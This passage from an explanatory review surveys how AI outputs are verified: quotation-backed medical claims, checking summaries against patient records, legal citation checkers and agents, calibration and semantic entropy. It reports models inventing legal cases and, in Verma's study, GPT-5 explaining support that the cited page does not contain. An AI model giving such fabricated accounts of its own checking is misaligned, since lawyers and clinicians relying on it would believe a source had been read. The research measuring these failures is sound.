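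Judges have the most trouble with claims that are partly right. *MEDFACT* scored models and people on each label with F1, which combines the share of verdicts with that label that were correct and the share of true cases that were found. For "supported", people scored 96 out of 100 and the best model 84. For "partially supported", people scored 79 and the best model 56. In one error, a model accepted the whole of a claim recommending meditation, yoga and deep breathing for stress, although the evidence mentioned only meditation. In another, the model treated a description of a liver enzyme test as partial support for a claim about the test's normal range, which the evidence didn't give. Those models are now old, and the judge in *Verifiable by Construction* did much better with short quotations. The distinction still matters because most of the failures in that study are cases of partial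 support.

### From a claim to a quotation that proves it

Zhang and colleagues wanted clinicians to be able to verify answers without opening another document. They asked fourteen models to attach a word-for-word quotation from a guideline to every clinical claim, and measured where this failed.

The sources were four American guidelines, on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. GPT-4o mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total. One asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the subject with a patient. A single model selected the relevant sections for each question, and all fourteen models received the same ones, so differences in searching couldn't affect the comparison. Each model was told to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short quotation after each claim.

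Each sentence of an answer then went through these checks:

1. Does it make a clinical claim? The study counts a whole sentence as one claim, even if it contains several facts.
2. Does a citation follow it?
3. Does the quotation appear in the cited section? A program compares the text, allowing for differences in formatting and for an ellipsis.
4. Do the quotations support the claim fully, partially or not at all, or do they contradict it? The judge sees only the question, the claim and the quotations.

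Only the claim filter and the judge in step 4 are language models. The table shows the results of the checks for three of the fourteen models. All figures are percentages of each model's claims.

| Claims remaining | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a citation | 98.0 | 99.8 | 74.8 |
| With a word-for-word quotation | 98.0 | 98.3 | 56.5 |
| At least partially supported | 97.7 | 98.3 | 47.0 |
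| Fully supported | 37.1 | 75.6 | 24.9 |
| Fully supported, after a search for better quotations | 85.1 | 92.7 | 38.6 |

Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims, and 645 of them had a genuine quotation. The quotations fully supported 244 of those claims, partially supported 399, and did not support two. No claim contradicted its quotation. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, failed at the earlier step of quoting a source. It left many claims without a citation and misquoted the guidelines.

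Partial support usually means that the claim contains a detail the quotation lacks. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended telling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation included the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks, so a reader could not use it to confirm when to start the drug.

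GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 77% of its quoted claims, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 5. Sentence length explains only a small part of this difference. Long sentences contain more details to support, and just over half of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But GPT-5.4 did better at every length. If Claude Opus 5's claims had had the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4's, and its success rate at each length had stayed the same, its overall rate would have been about 45%.

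The missing evidence was mostly in the sections the models had already read. The researchers gave the judge those sections and asked it to copy out a passage for each unsupported detail, and a program confirmed that the passage was genuine. This added 316 of Claude Opus 5's claims to the 244, which gives the 85.1%. The second search was less strict than the first test because nobody rechecked whether the new passages completed the support.

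Another 98 of Claude Opus 5's claims still lacked full support. Of these, 54 were stronger than the quotation, covered more patients, or presented an association as a cause. These mismatches deserve more attention than a missing detail because they can change the advice, for instance by turning a treatment doctors may consider into one they should give. The study didn't search for better quotations in these cases, so some of the claims may still be faithful to the guideline.

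The instructions account for part of the low score. When the researchers asked for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes" instead of a short one, the fully supported share rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Repeating the original test twice gave Claude Opus 5 scores of 43.4% and 43.2%, so 37.1% was its worst result of three. A different judge, Grok 4.3, gave both models lower scores but still scored GPT-5.4 much higher than Claude Opus 5. The gap between the two models looks real, but the exact percentages depend on the prompt, the run and the judge.

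The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers built every question from a guideline passage that contained the answer, whereas a doctor may ask about something the guidelines don't cover. DeepSeek V4 Flash served as the claim filter and judge and was also one of the fourteen models tested, although checks with alternative judges showed no sign that it favoured its own outputs. Advice that is fully supported by a quotation can still be bad if the guideline is outdated.

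### SourceCheckup and the 60% to 65% figure

SourceCheckup, an earlier study published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, measured the same problem by checking whether the web sources a model cited for medical questions supported what it wrote. According to a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, 30% of individual statements from GPT-4 with retrieval were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported.

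The two numbers differ because one unsupported statement is enough for a response to fail. If failures were independent, a five-statement response would be fully supported 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The actual share was about half, which suggests that the failures were concentrated in some responses. A score per statement is useful for comparing models, but a doctor who acts on a whole answer needs to know how often every statement in it is supported.

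SourceCheckup accepts support from anywhere in a cited source, while Zhang and colleagues require it in the quotation itself. The difference between the 30% in the first study and the 63% of Claude Opus 5's claims that lacked full support in the second therefore shouldn't be read as a decline.

*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) gives another figure, that sources support only 60% to 65% of AI-generated medical information. That information concerned the quality of clinical trials, not patient care. GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 read reports of 97 trials of mental health programmes and assessed each trial's risk of bias, meaning how far flaws in the trial could have distorted its results. A search program then found five passages from the report for each assessment, and GPT-5 judged whether the passages supported the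 assessment.

GPT-5 always agreed with the human reviewers on the overall risk of bias once the researchers had merged the finer grades into two categories. Yet the passages supported only about 63% of these conclusions. A model can reach the accepted answer without giving reasons found in the source, and a test of accuracy alone would not detect this.

The 60% to 65% figure also depends on the search. The researchers counted a claim as a hallucination if the passages the search found didn't support it, even if the support was elsewhere in the report. The rate of support rose as they increased the number of passages from one to three to five, so it might have risen further with more. Some correct assessments may also have no passage to support them, such as "The report doesn't explain how patients were assigned", because they describe something the report leaves out.

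### Checking a summary against the chart

Facts about the patient, such as whether their eGFR is 48, have to be checked against the patient's own record because a guideline doesn't contain them. That record may contain hundreds of notes by different people, and Chung and colleagues designed VeriFact to search it. The system splits both the summary and the record into short statements. For each statement in the summary, it finds up to 50 relevant statements from the record and gives them, with their dates and note types, to a model that judges the claim.

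Three labels are useful for this kind of check because they call for different responses:

- **Supported.** The record establishes the claim.
- **Contradicted.** The record conflicts with the claim, so someone has to correct one of them.
- **Not addressed.** The record doesn't mention the matter. The claim may be invented, or it may be something that the patient told the doctor this morning.

VeriFact's second label, "Not Supported", also covers claims that are only partly right. In one example, a summary stated that a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. Nurses had recorded that he had the tube for a procedure and that staff removed it soon afterwards, so the judge labeled the claim "Not Supported". The summary also mentioned vomiting, which was not in any of the retrieved notes, and the judge labeled that claim "Not Addressed".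 But it labeled a history of heart muscle disease "Not Supported", with the explanation that the notes didn't mention it, when VeriFact's definitions called for "Not Addressed".

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from hospital summaries of 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the work took 1,618 hours. VeriFact recognised supported statements well but often chose "Not Supported" where the clinicians had chosen "Not Addressed". Merging these two labels raised its agreement with the clinicians by 10 to 15 percentage points on summaries written by doctors.

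When checking summaries written by a language model, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict on 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. Chung and colleagues suggest from this that VeriFact outperforms the average clinician, but the comparison favours VeriFact because a majority verdict removes some individual mistakes. A single clinician would probably also agree with the majority more often than with another clinician.

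The clinicians disagreed most about possible errors. Among claims in the model's summaries that at least one of the three had labelled "Not Supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. When two clinicians agree and the third doesn't, one pair in three agrees, so the three must have been split on most of these claims. This disagreement about which claims are wrong limits how well anyone can measure a checker's recall.

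VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, where agreement was about 79% even with the two negative labels merged. The doctors had spoken to the patients and seen notes that were missing from the data, so many of their true statements had no support in the record. If a doctor corrected a model's draft from memory, the checker would flag the correction for the same reason, and the doctor would have to recognise the false alarm.

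### Fixed rules in place of a judge

Software can also compare a summary with the record without using a language model as the judge. One approach reduces each claim to four fields and compares them with a chart entry. The table shows this comparison for an invented claim, "He takes 20 mg of lisinopril a day" (lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor).

| Field | Claim | Chart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Lisinopril | Lisinopril | Match |
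| Attribute | Daily dose | Daily dose | Match |
| Value | 20 mg | 10 mg | Conflict |
| Time | Now | 4 May to 2 June, then stopped | Conflict |

The reviewer can see what is wrong, and the program gives the same result every time. The time field is especially useful because a claim about a drug the patient no longer takes may exactly match an old note. These rules only establish what the patient takes, so checking for safe doses and interactions requires separate rules.

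*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) tests a related system that checks numbers, dates, negation and logical implication, and also measures how similar two statements are. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, its precision was 0.89 and its recall was 0.82. The system uses fixed rules partly because a language model used as a judge can hallucinate too. But the rules need statements that fit their fields. For example, "His kidney function has been drifting down" contains no value or date to compare, although a clinician could easily confirm it from a series of blood tests.

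### Errors that are already in the chart

Both kinds of checker treat the record as true, but charts contain wrong diagnoses, misunderstandings and outdated text copied from earlier notes. Chung and colleagues point out that an error can remain in old notes after a doctor has corrected it in a new one. VeriFact may then retrieve an old note and use it to support a false claim.

Language models can add to these errors, since they now write notes as well as read them. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) used a model to insert an unconfirmed diagnosis, worded as a possibility, into a note in each of 300 hospital records. A second model then summarised each record. The edit caused the diagnosis to reappear in 24.6% of summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was unrelated. The figures for other models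 ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Standard quality scores for the summaries didn't detectably change.

The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, which was faithful to the record, so a claim checker would probably label the claim "Supported". A clinician who reviewed 24 of the cases considered only 14 of the planted diagnoses unwarranted. Seven of these reached the summary, and the clinician thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care.

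A hospital could reduce the risk by recording which notes a model wrote and not counting them as independent evidence. If a summary and the note that supports it come from the same AI draft, their agreement doesn't confirm anything. A laboratory result or a doctor's own examination is better evidence because it has a separate origin.

### Omissions

Checking each claim doesn't reveal omissions, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact has this limitation. In their study, the model's summaries had a median length of 164 words, compared with 334 for the doctors'. A short summary can score high for support because it contains little information.

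To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the source and check it against the summary. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) evaluated 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors checked whether each sentence in the note had a basis in the transcript, then went through the transcript to see whether the note had left out anything clinically relevant. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment.

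| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences examined | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (16.7% of the errors) |

The two rates have different denominators, so the counts are easier to compare. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors. A claim checker that removed every hallucination would have left 77% of the major errors in the notes.

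Improving the instructions over several versions of one prompt reduced major omissions in a set of 25 notes from 61 to none. But the notes got worse when GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This method produced 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations, compared with 24 and 4 when GPT-4 wrote the note directly from the transcript. Splitting a text into facts may be a bad way to write a summary, even if it helps a checker. The researchers were testing prompts for their own product on one model that is now old, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

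A hospital record is also much longer than a consultation transcript. It can contain thousands of facts, most of which don't belong in a summary, so a checker that flagged every missing one would be useless. Someone has to decide which facts matter, and that depends on the medical decision being made. The old discharge letter that mentions angioedema might be irrelevant to a summary of the patient's knee operation, but it is essential when a doctor is about to prescribe an ACE inhibitor. A more practical check starts from the proposed drug and searches the whole record for reasons not to give it.

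## Checking legal citations

Searching a patient's whole record for a reason not to give a drug is a large task, because the reason could be anywhere. Checking a legal citation is a smaller one, because a complete citation gives the page where the support should be. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, explains the American format with a real case. The citation begins with the names of the parties, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, and continues:

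> 217 F.R.D. 309, 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003)

The opinion begins on page 309 of volume 217 of *Federal Rules Decisions*, a published series of opinions, which lawyers call a reporter. The pinpoint citation, 322, is the page that is supposed to support the lawyer's statement. The brackets give the year and the court, which is a federal trial court in New York.

One court filing cited a real case correctly but attributed to it a quotation about a "nondelegable" duty to supervise that doesn't appear in the opinion. A reader who only confirmed that the case exists would have missed the error.

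### Five kinds of error

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the errors they found in court filings into five kinds. The examples in the table come from real filings, except the pinpoint example, which comes from their own test material.

| Error | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" matches no case | A database lookup |
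| Mismatched name | The number given for *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | A database lookup |
| Wrong pinpoint | The support is on page 514, but the citation gives 511 | Reading the page, in a text with the reporter's page numbers |
| Misquotation | The words attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* aren't in the opinion | A text search of the opinion |
| Misrepresented holding | A brief cites *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about defamation that the opinion doesn't discuss | Reading the opinion |

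A program can do the lookups and the text search if it has the opinion and allows for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers add to quotations. A person or a model has to read the opinion to check claim support, meaning whether the opinion supports the statement.

None of the five categories covers a real case, accurately described, that a later court has overruled. CourtListener, the free database that Liu and colleagues used, doesn't record whether a precedent still stands. Statutes go out of date too. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) examined 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that about half cite provisions that have since changed or lapsed. A model trained on those decisions could cite a provision that is no longer in force.

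### How often models invent cases

Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT made up citations by giving the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of it, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each had been the default model for free users. The researchers looked up more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and in Westlaw, a subscription database, and counted those that matched no case or had the wrong name.

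The early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would contain at least one invented case 12% of the time at the GPT-4o rate and 49% at the GPT-5.1 rate. The newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. These rates understate citation errors because they exclude real cases that don't support what the model wrote.

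GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model, and the best models of late 2026 do much better on a related test. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues asked models about Thai law without giving them a search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of statutes and invented none. Gemini 4 Argon invented one of the 3,692 it cited. Five smaller open models invented between 24% and 53% of the sections they cited. Most models that were given a search tool and used it invented very few.

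Statute citations are an easier test than case citations because sections are numbered in sequence, so a guessed number often belongs to a real section, while a random volume and page number rarely marks the start of a case. A real section may still be irrelevant. Without search, all but one of the 13 commercial models had F1 scores between 0.26 and 0.60 (out of 1) for citing the sections the court had relied on.

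People still cite older hallucination rates for commercial legal research tools. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that tools that retrieve legal documents before answering hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. Sellers had advertised some of these tools as free of hallucinations. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives rates of 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and the Westlaw tool answered 42% accurately.

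Those figures show that retrieval reduced hallucination without ending it, but they don't measure the tools that lawyers use now. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products have changed, but it also describes an April 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a lawyer who uses a newer tool still has to check the result.

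### How a checking agent works

Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark, LePhantomCite, to test whether software can catch all five kinds of error. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. Another 300 excerpts contain language models' statements of what a case held, which the researchers verified by hand in Westlaw. The 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of those have an error.

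The checker is an agent, a language model that chooses its next action and uses tools. It can look up a citation, download an opinion, search the opinion's text or search the web. It keeps a list of every citation, quotation and stated holding in the excerpt, marks each as correct, hallucinated or pending, and updates the list after every action. It has to stop after 30 actions.

In one excerpt, a brief attributes two short quotations to *Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09. GPT-5 checked them in this order:

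1. It looked up page 608 and found nothing, because no case begins on that page.
2. It tried page 599 of the same volume and found *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*.
3. It downloaded the opinion and confirmed the quotations, but the text had no reporter page numbers.
4. It searched the web and found other legal documents that give page numbers for the quotations, so it didn't flag the pinpoint.

The table shows recall, in percent, on the 390 excerpts reserved for testing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used its own method instead of the researchers'.

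| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| Mismatched name | 100.0 | 83.8 |
| Wrong pinpoint | 52.8 | 3.6 |
| Misquotation | 95.2 | 71.7 |
| Misrepresented holding | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| All errors | 84.4 | 62.8 |
| Flags that were correct | 40.8 | 76.1 |

GPT-5 found every invented case and every mismatched name, but only about half of the wrong page numbers. Claude Code found only 3.6% of the wrong page numbers. The study reports a 14-point margin of error for that figure, which can't be right, but such a low rate is consistent with Claude Code's overall recall. The agents missed wrong page numbers partly because about a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

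Other failures came from how the agent worked. GPT-5 ran out of actions before reaching 37% of the errors it missed, and in 40% of excerpts it had repeated a citation lookup. It missed another 31% because it stopped early, overlooked part of the text or returned its answer in the wrong format. These problems would probably be worse on a whole document, since most excerpts contain only a few citations and the longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000.

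Although the researchers hadn't planned it, the agent also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "Sims v. Aherns" for *Sims v. Ahrens*. But nearly six in ten of GPT-5's flags were wrong, even though about a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error. In a careful brief, where errors are rarer, a larger share of its flags would be false alarms.

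### Does the opinion support the statement?

Checking a citation involves finding the opinion and reading it to see whether it supports the claim. Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested only the reading in *When Citations Mislead?*. They gave seven models the full text of a decision by New York's highest court and a one-line description of it, like those lawyers put in brackets after a citation. Each model had to judge whether the decision supported the description, contradicted it or didn't address it. A language model had written the 3,396 descriptions and altered three-quarters of them to make them wrong.

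The best model was right 97% of the time. Overall, the seven models accepted 4.3% of the descriptions that the decision contradicted, but 15.4% of those that added something not in the decision. A model can detect a contradiction by finding the sentence that conflicts with the description, but it has to check the whole decision to establish that something is missing.

Some of these mistakes occurred because the models used general legal knowledge to fill in what the decision didn't say. One decision mentions a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, and the description called the crime "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The section does cover that crime, but the decision doesn't use those words. Most of the models accepted the description, as many lawyers would. This kind of mistake is more dangerous when a court has departed from the usual rule, because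 a model may then accept a description that states the usual rule instead of what the court decided.

A search may also fail to find any case that supports the lawyer's point. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, simulated this with multiple-choice questions about which holding a citation refers to. In 1,670 of them, the right holding was missing, so the correct answer was "none". Six general-purpose language models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. A lawyer who used such an answer in a brief would be citing a real case for something it doesn't support.

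### The right case but the wrong page

Verma tested how well models detect this kind of mismatch as it becomes less obvious. He altered real citations in three ways, then gave the model the paragraph and the text of the cited source. If the citation had a pinpoint, the model was given only the cited page or pages. The table shows the range of recall across fourteen model configurations.

| Replacement | In court opinions | In briefs |
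|---|---|---|
| A case from an unrelated document | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited in the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Another page of the same case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

The models mostly judged whether the page was about the right subject. One paragraph quotes a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context" and cites a lawsuit over securities in a Trump casino. The quotation is on page 364. Verma changed the pinpoint citation to page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the changed citation, explaining that the page explicitly says a misrepresentation must be considered in context, but the page contains no such sentence.

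For about two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 gave an explanation that described support that wasn't there. A lawyer who relied on such an explanation would be worse off than one with no checker, because she would believe that somebody had read the page. When GPT-5 missed an error in a paragraph containing a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search could have flagged most of these errors.

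Verma then told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it discussed the right area of law. For GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, these instructions raised recall on the wrong pages in court opinions from 59.8% to 73.2%. But they also led it to flag more correct citations, raising its false positive rate from 13.1% to 19.5%.

Some of the replacement pages may support the statement by chance. Three legal analysts agreed with the study's labels for 88% of a small sample from court opinions and 84% of a sample from briefs, so the true recall could be somewhat higher. A wrong page in a real filing may also be a typing error in a sound argument, which is less serious than misrepresenting a holding. The test is still informative because a checker that accepts the wrong page hasn't verified that the page supports the statement, even if the argument is correct.

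### A filing with 100 citations

Suppose a filing has 100 pinpoint citations and five give the wrong page. GPT-5.4 with reasoning would catch about three of the five (5 × 0.598) and miss two. It would also flag about twelve of the 95 correct citations (95 × 0.131). The table compares this with two other options, using the rates for court opinions.

| | GPT-5.4 with reasoning | The same model with stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 |
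|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 59.8% | 73.2% | 36.5% |
| False positive rate | 13.1% | 19.5% | 4.1% |
| Wrong pages caught | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Wrong pages missed | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Correct citations flagged | 12.4 | 18.5 | 3.9 |
| Flags that are correct | 19% | 16% | 32% |

Only one in five of GPT-5.4's flags is correct, because good citations outnumber bad ones 19 to 1. If only one of the 100 citations gave a wrong page, the model would still flag about 13 good ones and have a 40% chance of missing the bad one.

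The reviewer can use the flags to decide what to read first. She would read about 15 flagged pages and find three errors, or one for every five pages. To find the other two, she would have to read about 85 unflagged citations, or about 42 pages per error. If she stopped after the flagged pages, the filing would probably still contain an error, because the checker has only about an 8% chance of catching all five if its misses are independent.

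The stricter instructions add about seven flags and catch 0.7 more errors, or ten extra pages to read for each additional error. That much extra reading is reasonable for a lawyer who could face sanctions, but she would have to keep reading carefully after a long run of false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 would raise far fewer false alarms but would miss three of the five errors.

A filing is a brief, and the models did better on briefs than on court opinions. GPT-5.4 with reasoning had a recall of 82.0% and a false positive rate of 14.4% on briefs, so it would catch four of the five errors and wrongly flag about 14 good citations. This estimate is less certain because the briefs had only 145 pinpoint citations, compared with 1,074 in the court opinions.

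Reviewers are more likely to catch errors if they check for each kind with the simplest method that can detect it. A program can look up every case and search for every quotation before a language model reads anything. The model should then copy out the sentence that supports each statement, and a program can confirm that the sentence is on the cited page, as Zhang and colleagues did with medical guidelines. This check would expose the support that GPT-5 invented for the casino case. The lawyer would still have to judge whether a genuine sentence is enough to support her argument.

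### When the database is incomplete

A lookup can only confirm a case that the database contains. CourtListener had no match for about 10% of the citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, mostly because those citations used numbers assigned by Westlaw or Lexis. The test excerpts included 132 real citations of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged 11%.

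The better agents checked other sources before they decided. GPT-5 couldn't find a 2006 ruling, *Walters v. Benedict College*, in CourtListener, but it found a federal court document that cites the ruling under the same number. Claude Code often searched for the content of the opinion instead, which can confirm that a case exists but not that the number in the brief is correct.

Gaps in a reference database can also distort a model's measured error rate. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, collected 400 answers from four models to questions about Ukrainian law and looked up the cited provisions in a database built from court decisions. By this measure, 15% to 21% of the citations were hallucinations. Ten weeks later, after a routine update had made the database about 700 times larger, checking the same citations again gave a rate between 0.1% and 1.1%.

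The answers hadn't changed, so almost all of the apparent hallucinations came from gaps in the first database. Ovcharov also checked 54 citations that this database had flagged in a fifth system's answers, and all were real provisions. The larger database flagged only four. Two were invented, including article 393 of a housing code that ends at article 193. One was a real article that no decision in the database had cited. He couldn't classify the fourth, which may have been a repealed provision.

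A reported hallucination rate means little unless the evaluator says how complete the database used to check the citations was. Evaluators can test completeness by looking up a sample of citations known to be real and counting how many are missing. They can also leave out citations that they can't confirm or rule out using the database, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues did.

Databases can contain false entries as well. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and attached one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both added the full text of the fake case and linked its citations. Within days they replaced the text with an image and added warnings. Both have also occasionally linked an invented case to the real case with the same number,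 so a working link doesn't prove that the name is right.

### Who can look a case up

American court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. The federal courts' system charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 per search. Free copies often lack the page numbers used in the printed reporter, so a person without a subscription may be able to confirm that a case exists but not check the page cited.

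Checking citations is hardest for people who represent themselves in court. They have the most to gain from a model that can draft a legal argument, but they are the least likely to subscribe to a legal database or to know that the model may invent cases. They are also more likely to use a free model, and a free checking tool would have gaps in its database. Opposing lawyers and court staff then have to check the citations.

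Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with generally complete coverage of court decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal told a litigant that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues recommend similar public access in the United States, along with guidance for people without lawyers on how to verify a model's output. Free access would make it easier for everyone to look up cases, but someone would still have to read the opinions.

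## Estimating uncertainty and withholding an answer

A lawyer with 100 citations to read can't give all of them the same attention. Software can help by estimating how likely each output is to be wrong. It can then abstain (withhold the answer) or defer (send the case to a person). Both need a confidence score and a threshold below which the software abstains or defers.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. If only 60% are, the model is overconfident.

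ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, measured this mainly with the Brier score, which is the average of (confidence − outcome)². The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so lower is better. Another measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, giving larger groups more weight.

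Researchers tested 15 models on 200 general multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The best two scored 0.103. A human volunteer, who answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, scored 0.105.

A model can be well calibrated without its confidence showing which answers to check. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Researchers measure how well confidence scores separate the two with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

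### Three sources of a confidence score

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to compare three common kinds of score on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams.

| Score | How the system obtains it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | 0.585 |
| Token probabilities | Average the log probabilities of the tokens in its response | 0.400 |
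| Agreement | Ask eight times and find the share of samples with the commonest answer | 0.677 |

Agreement did best, though it takes eight times as much computation. Token probabilities did worse than chance, but an earlier study, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, found them better calibrated than stated confidence in every model it tested. The difference for GPT-4o was small, with Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.10. The results probably differ because the earlier study used the probability of the answer itself, while the newer one averaged over the whole response, and that average also reflects how predictable the wording is.

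A model's stated confidence is the easiest score to obtain, but it may hardly vary. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked three models to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Their average rating for the top diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2 and barely changed between cases that dermatologists found easy and those they found hard. The study advises against using these ratings to decide which cases a person should see.

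Developers have also begun to train decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text. The first, Jev, appeared in September 2026. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested 13 decision models and kept only answers with a probability of at least 0.90. This retained 69% of Jev's answers, and 15 of those 877 were wrong (1.7%). For Solar Decide Flash, 12.8% of the retained answers were wrong. The same threshold may therefore not be safe for every model, so a hospital would have to test it on the model it uses.

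### Semantic entropy

Agreement is easy to count in a multiple-choice test. In ordinary text, "The tenant had to write" and "Notice had to be in writing" are the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed for this problem, measures disagreement in meaning:

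1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses each token.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second model judges this.
3. Find the share *p* of the answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, by adding up −*p* ln *p* for all the groups.

This simpler version of the method needs only the text of the answers. The full version weights them by their token probabilities. The table gives a worked example with ten invented answers about what notice the court required in *Harlan*, the made-up case about the broken stair.

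| Meaning | Answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice had to be in writing | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Any form of notice was enough | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Notice had to go by registered post | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

Registered post has its own group because it implies writing, but writing doesn't imply registered post. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 (ln 10) if each meant something different. At an entropy of 0.90, the system might withhold the answer or ask a lawyer to read the case.

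Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, but the grouping can be wrong. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the method treated the model as uncertain, although both answers are right for most purposes.

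Now suppose the model answers all ten times that any form of notice was enough, perhaps because it learned the rule from an inaccurate summary. There is one group with *p* = 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and acknowledge that it doesn't help with errors the model makes consistently.

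### When every sample is wrong

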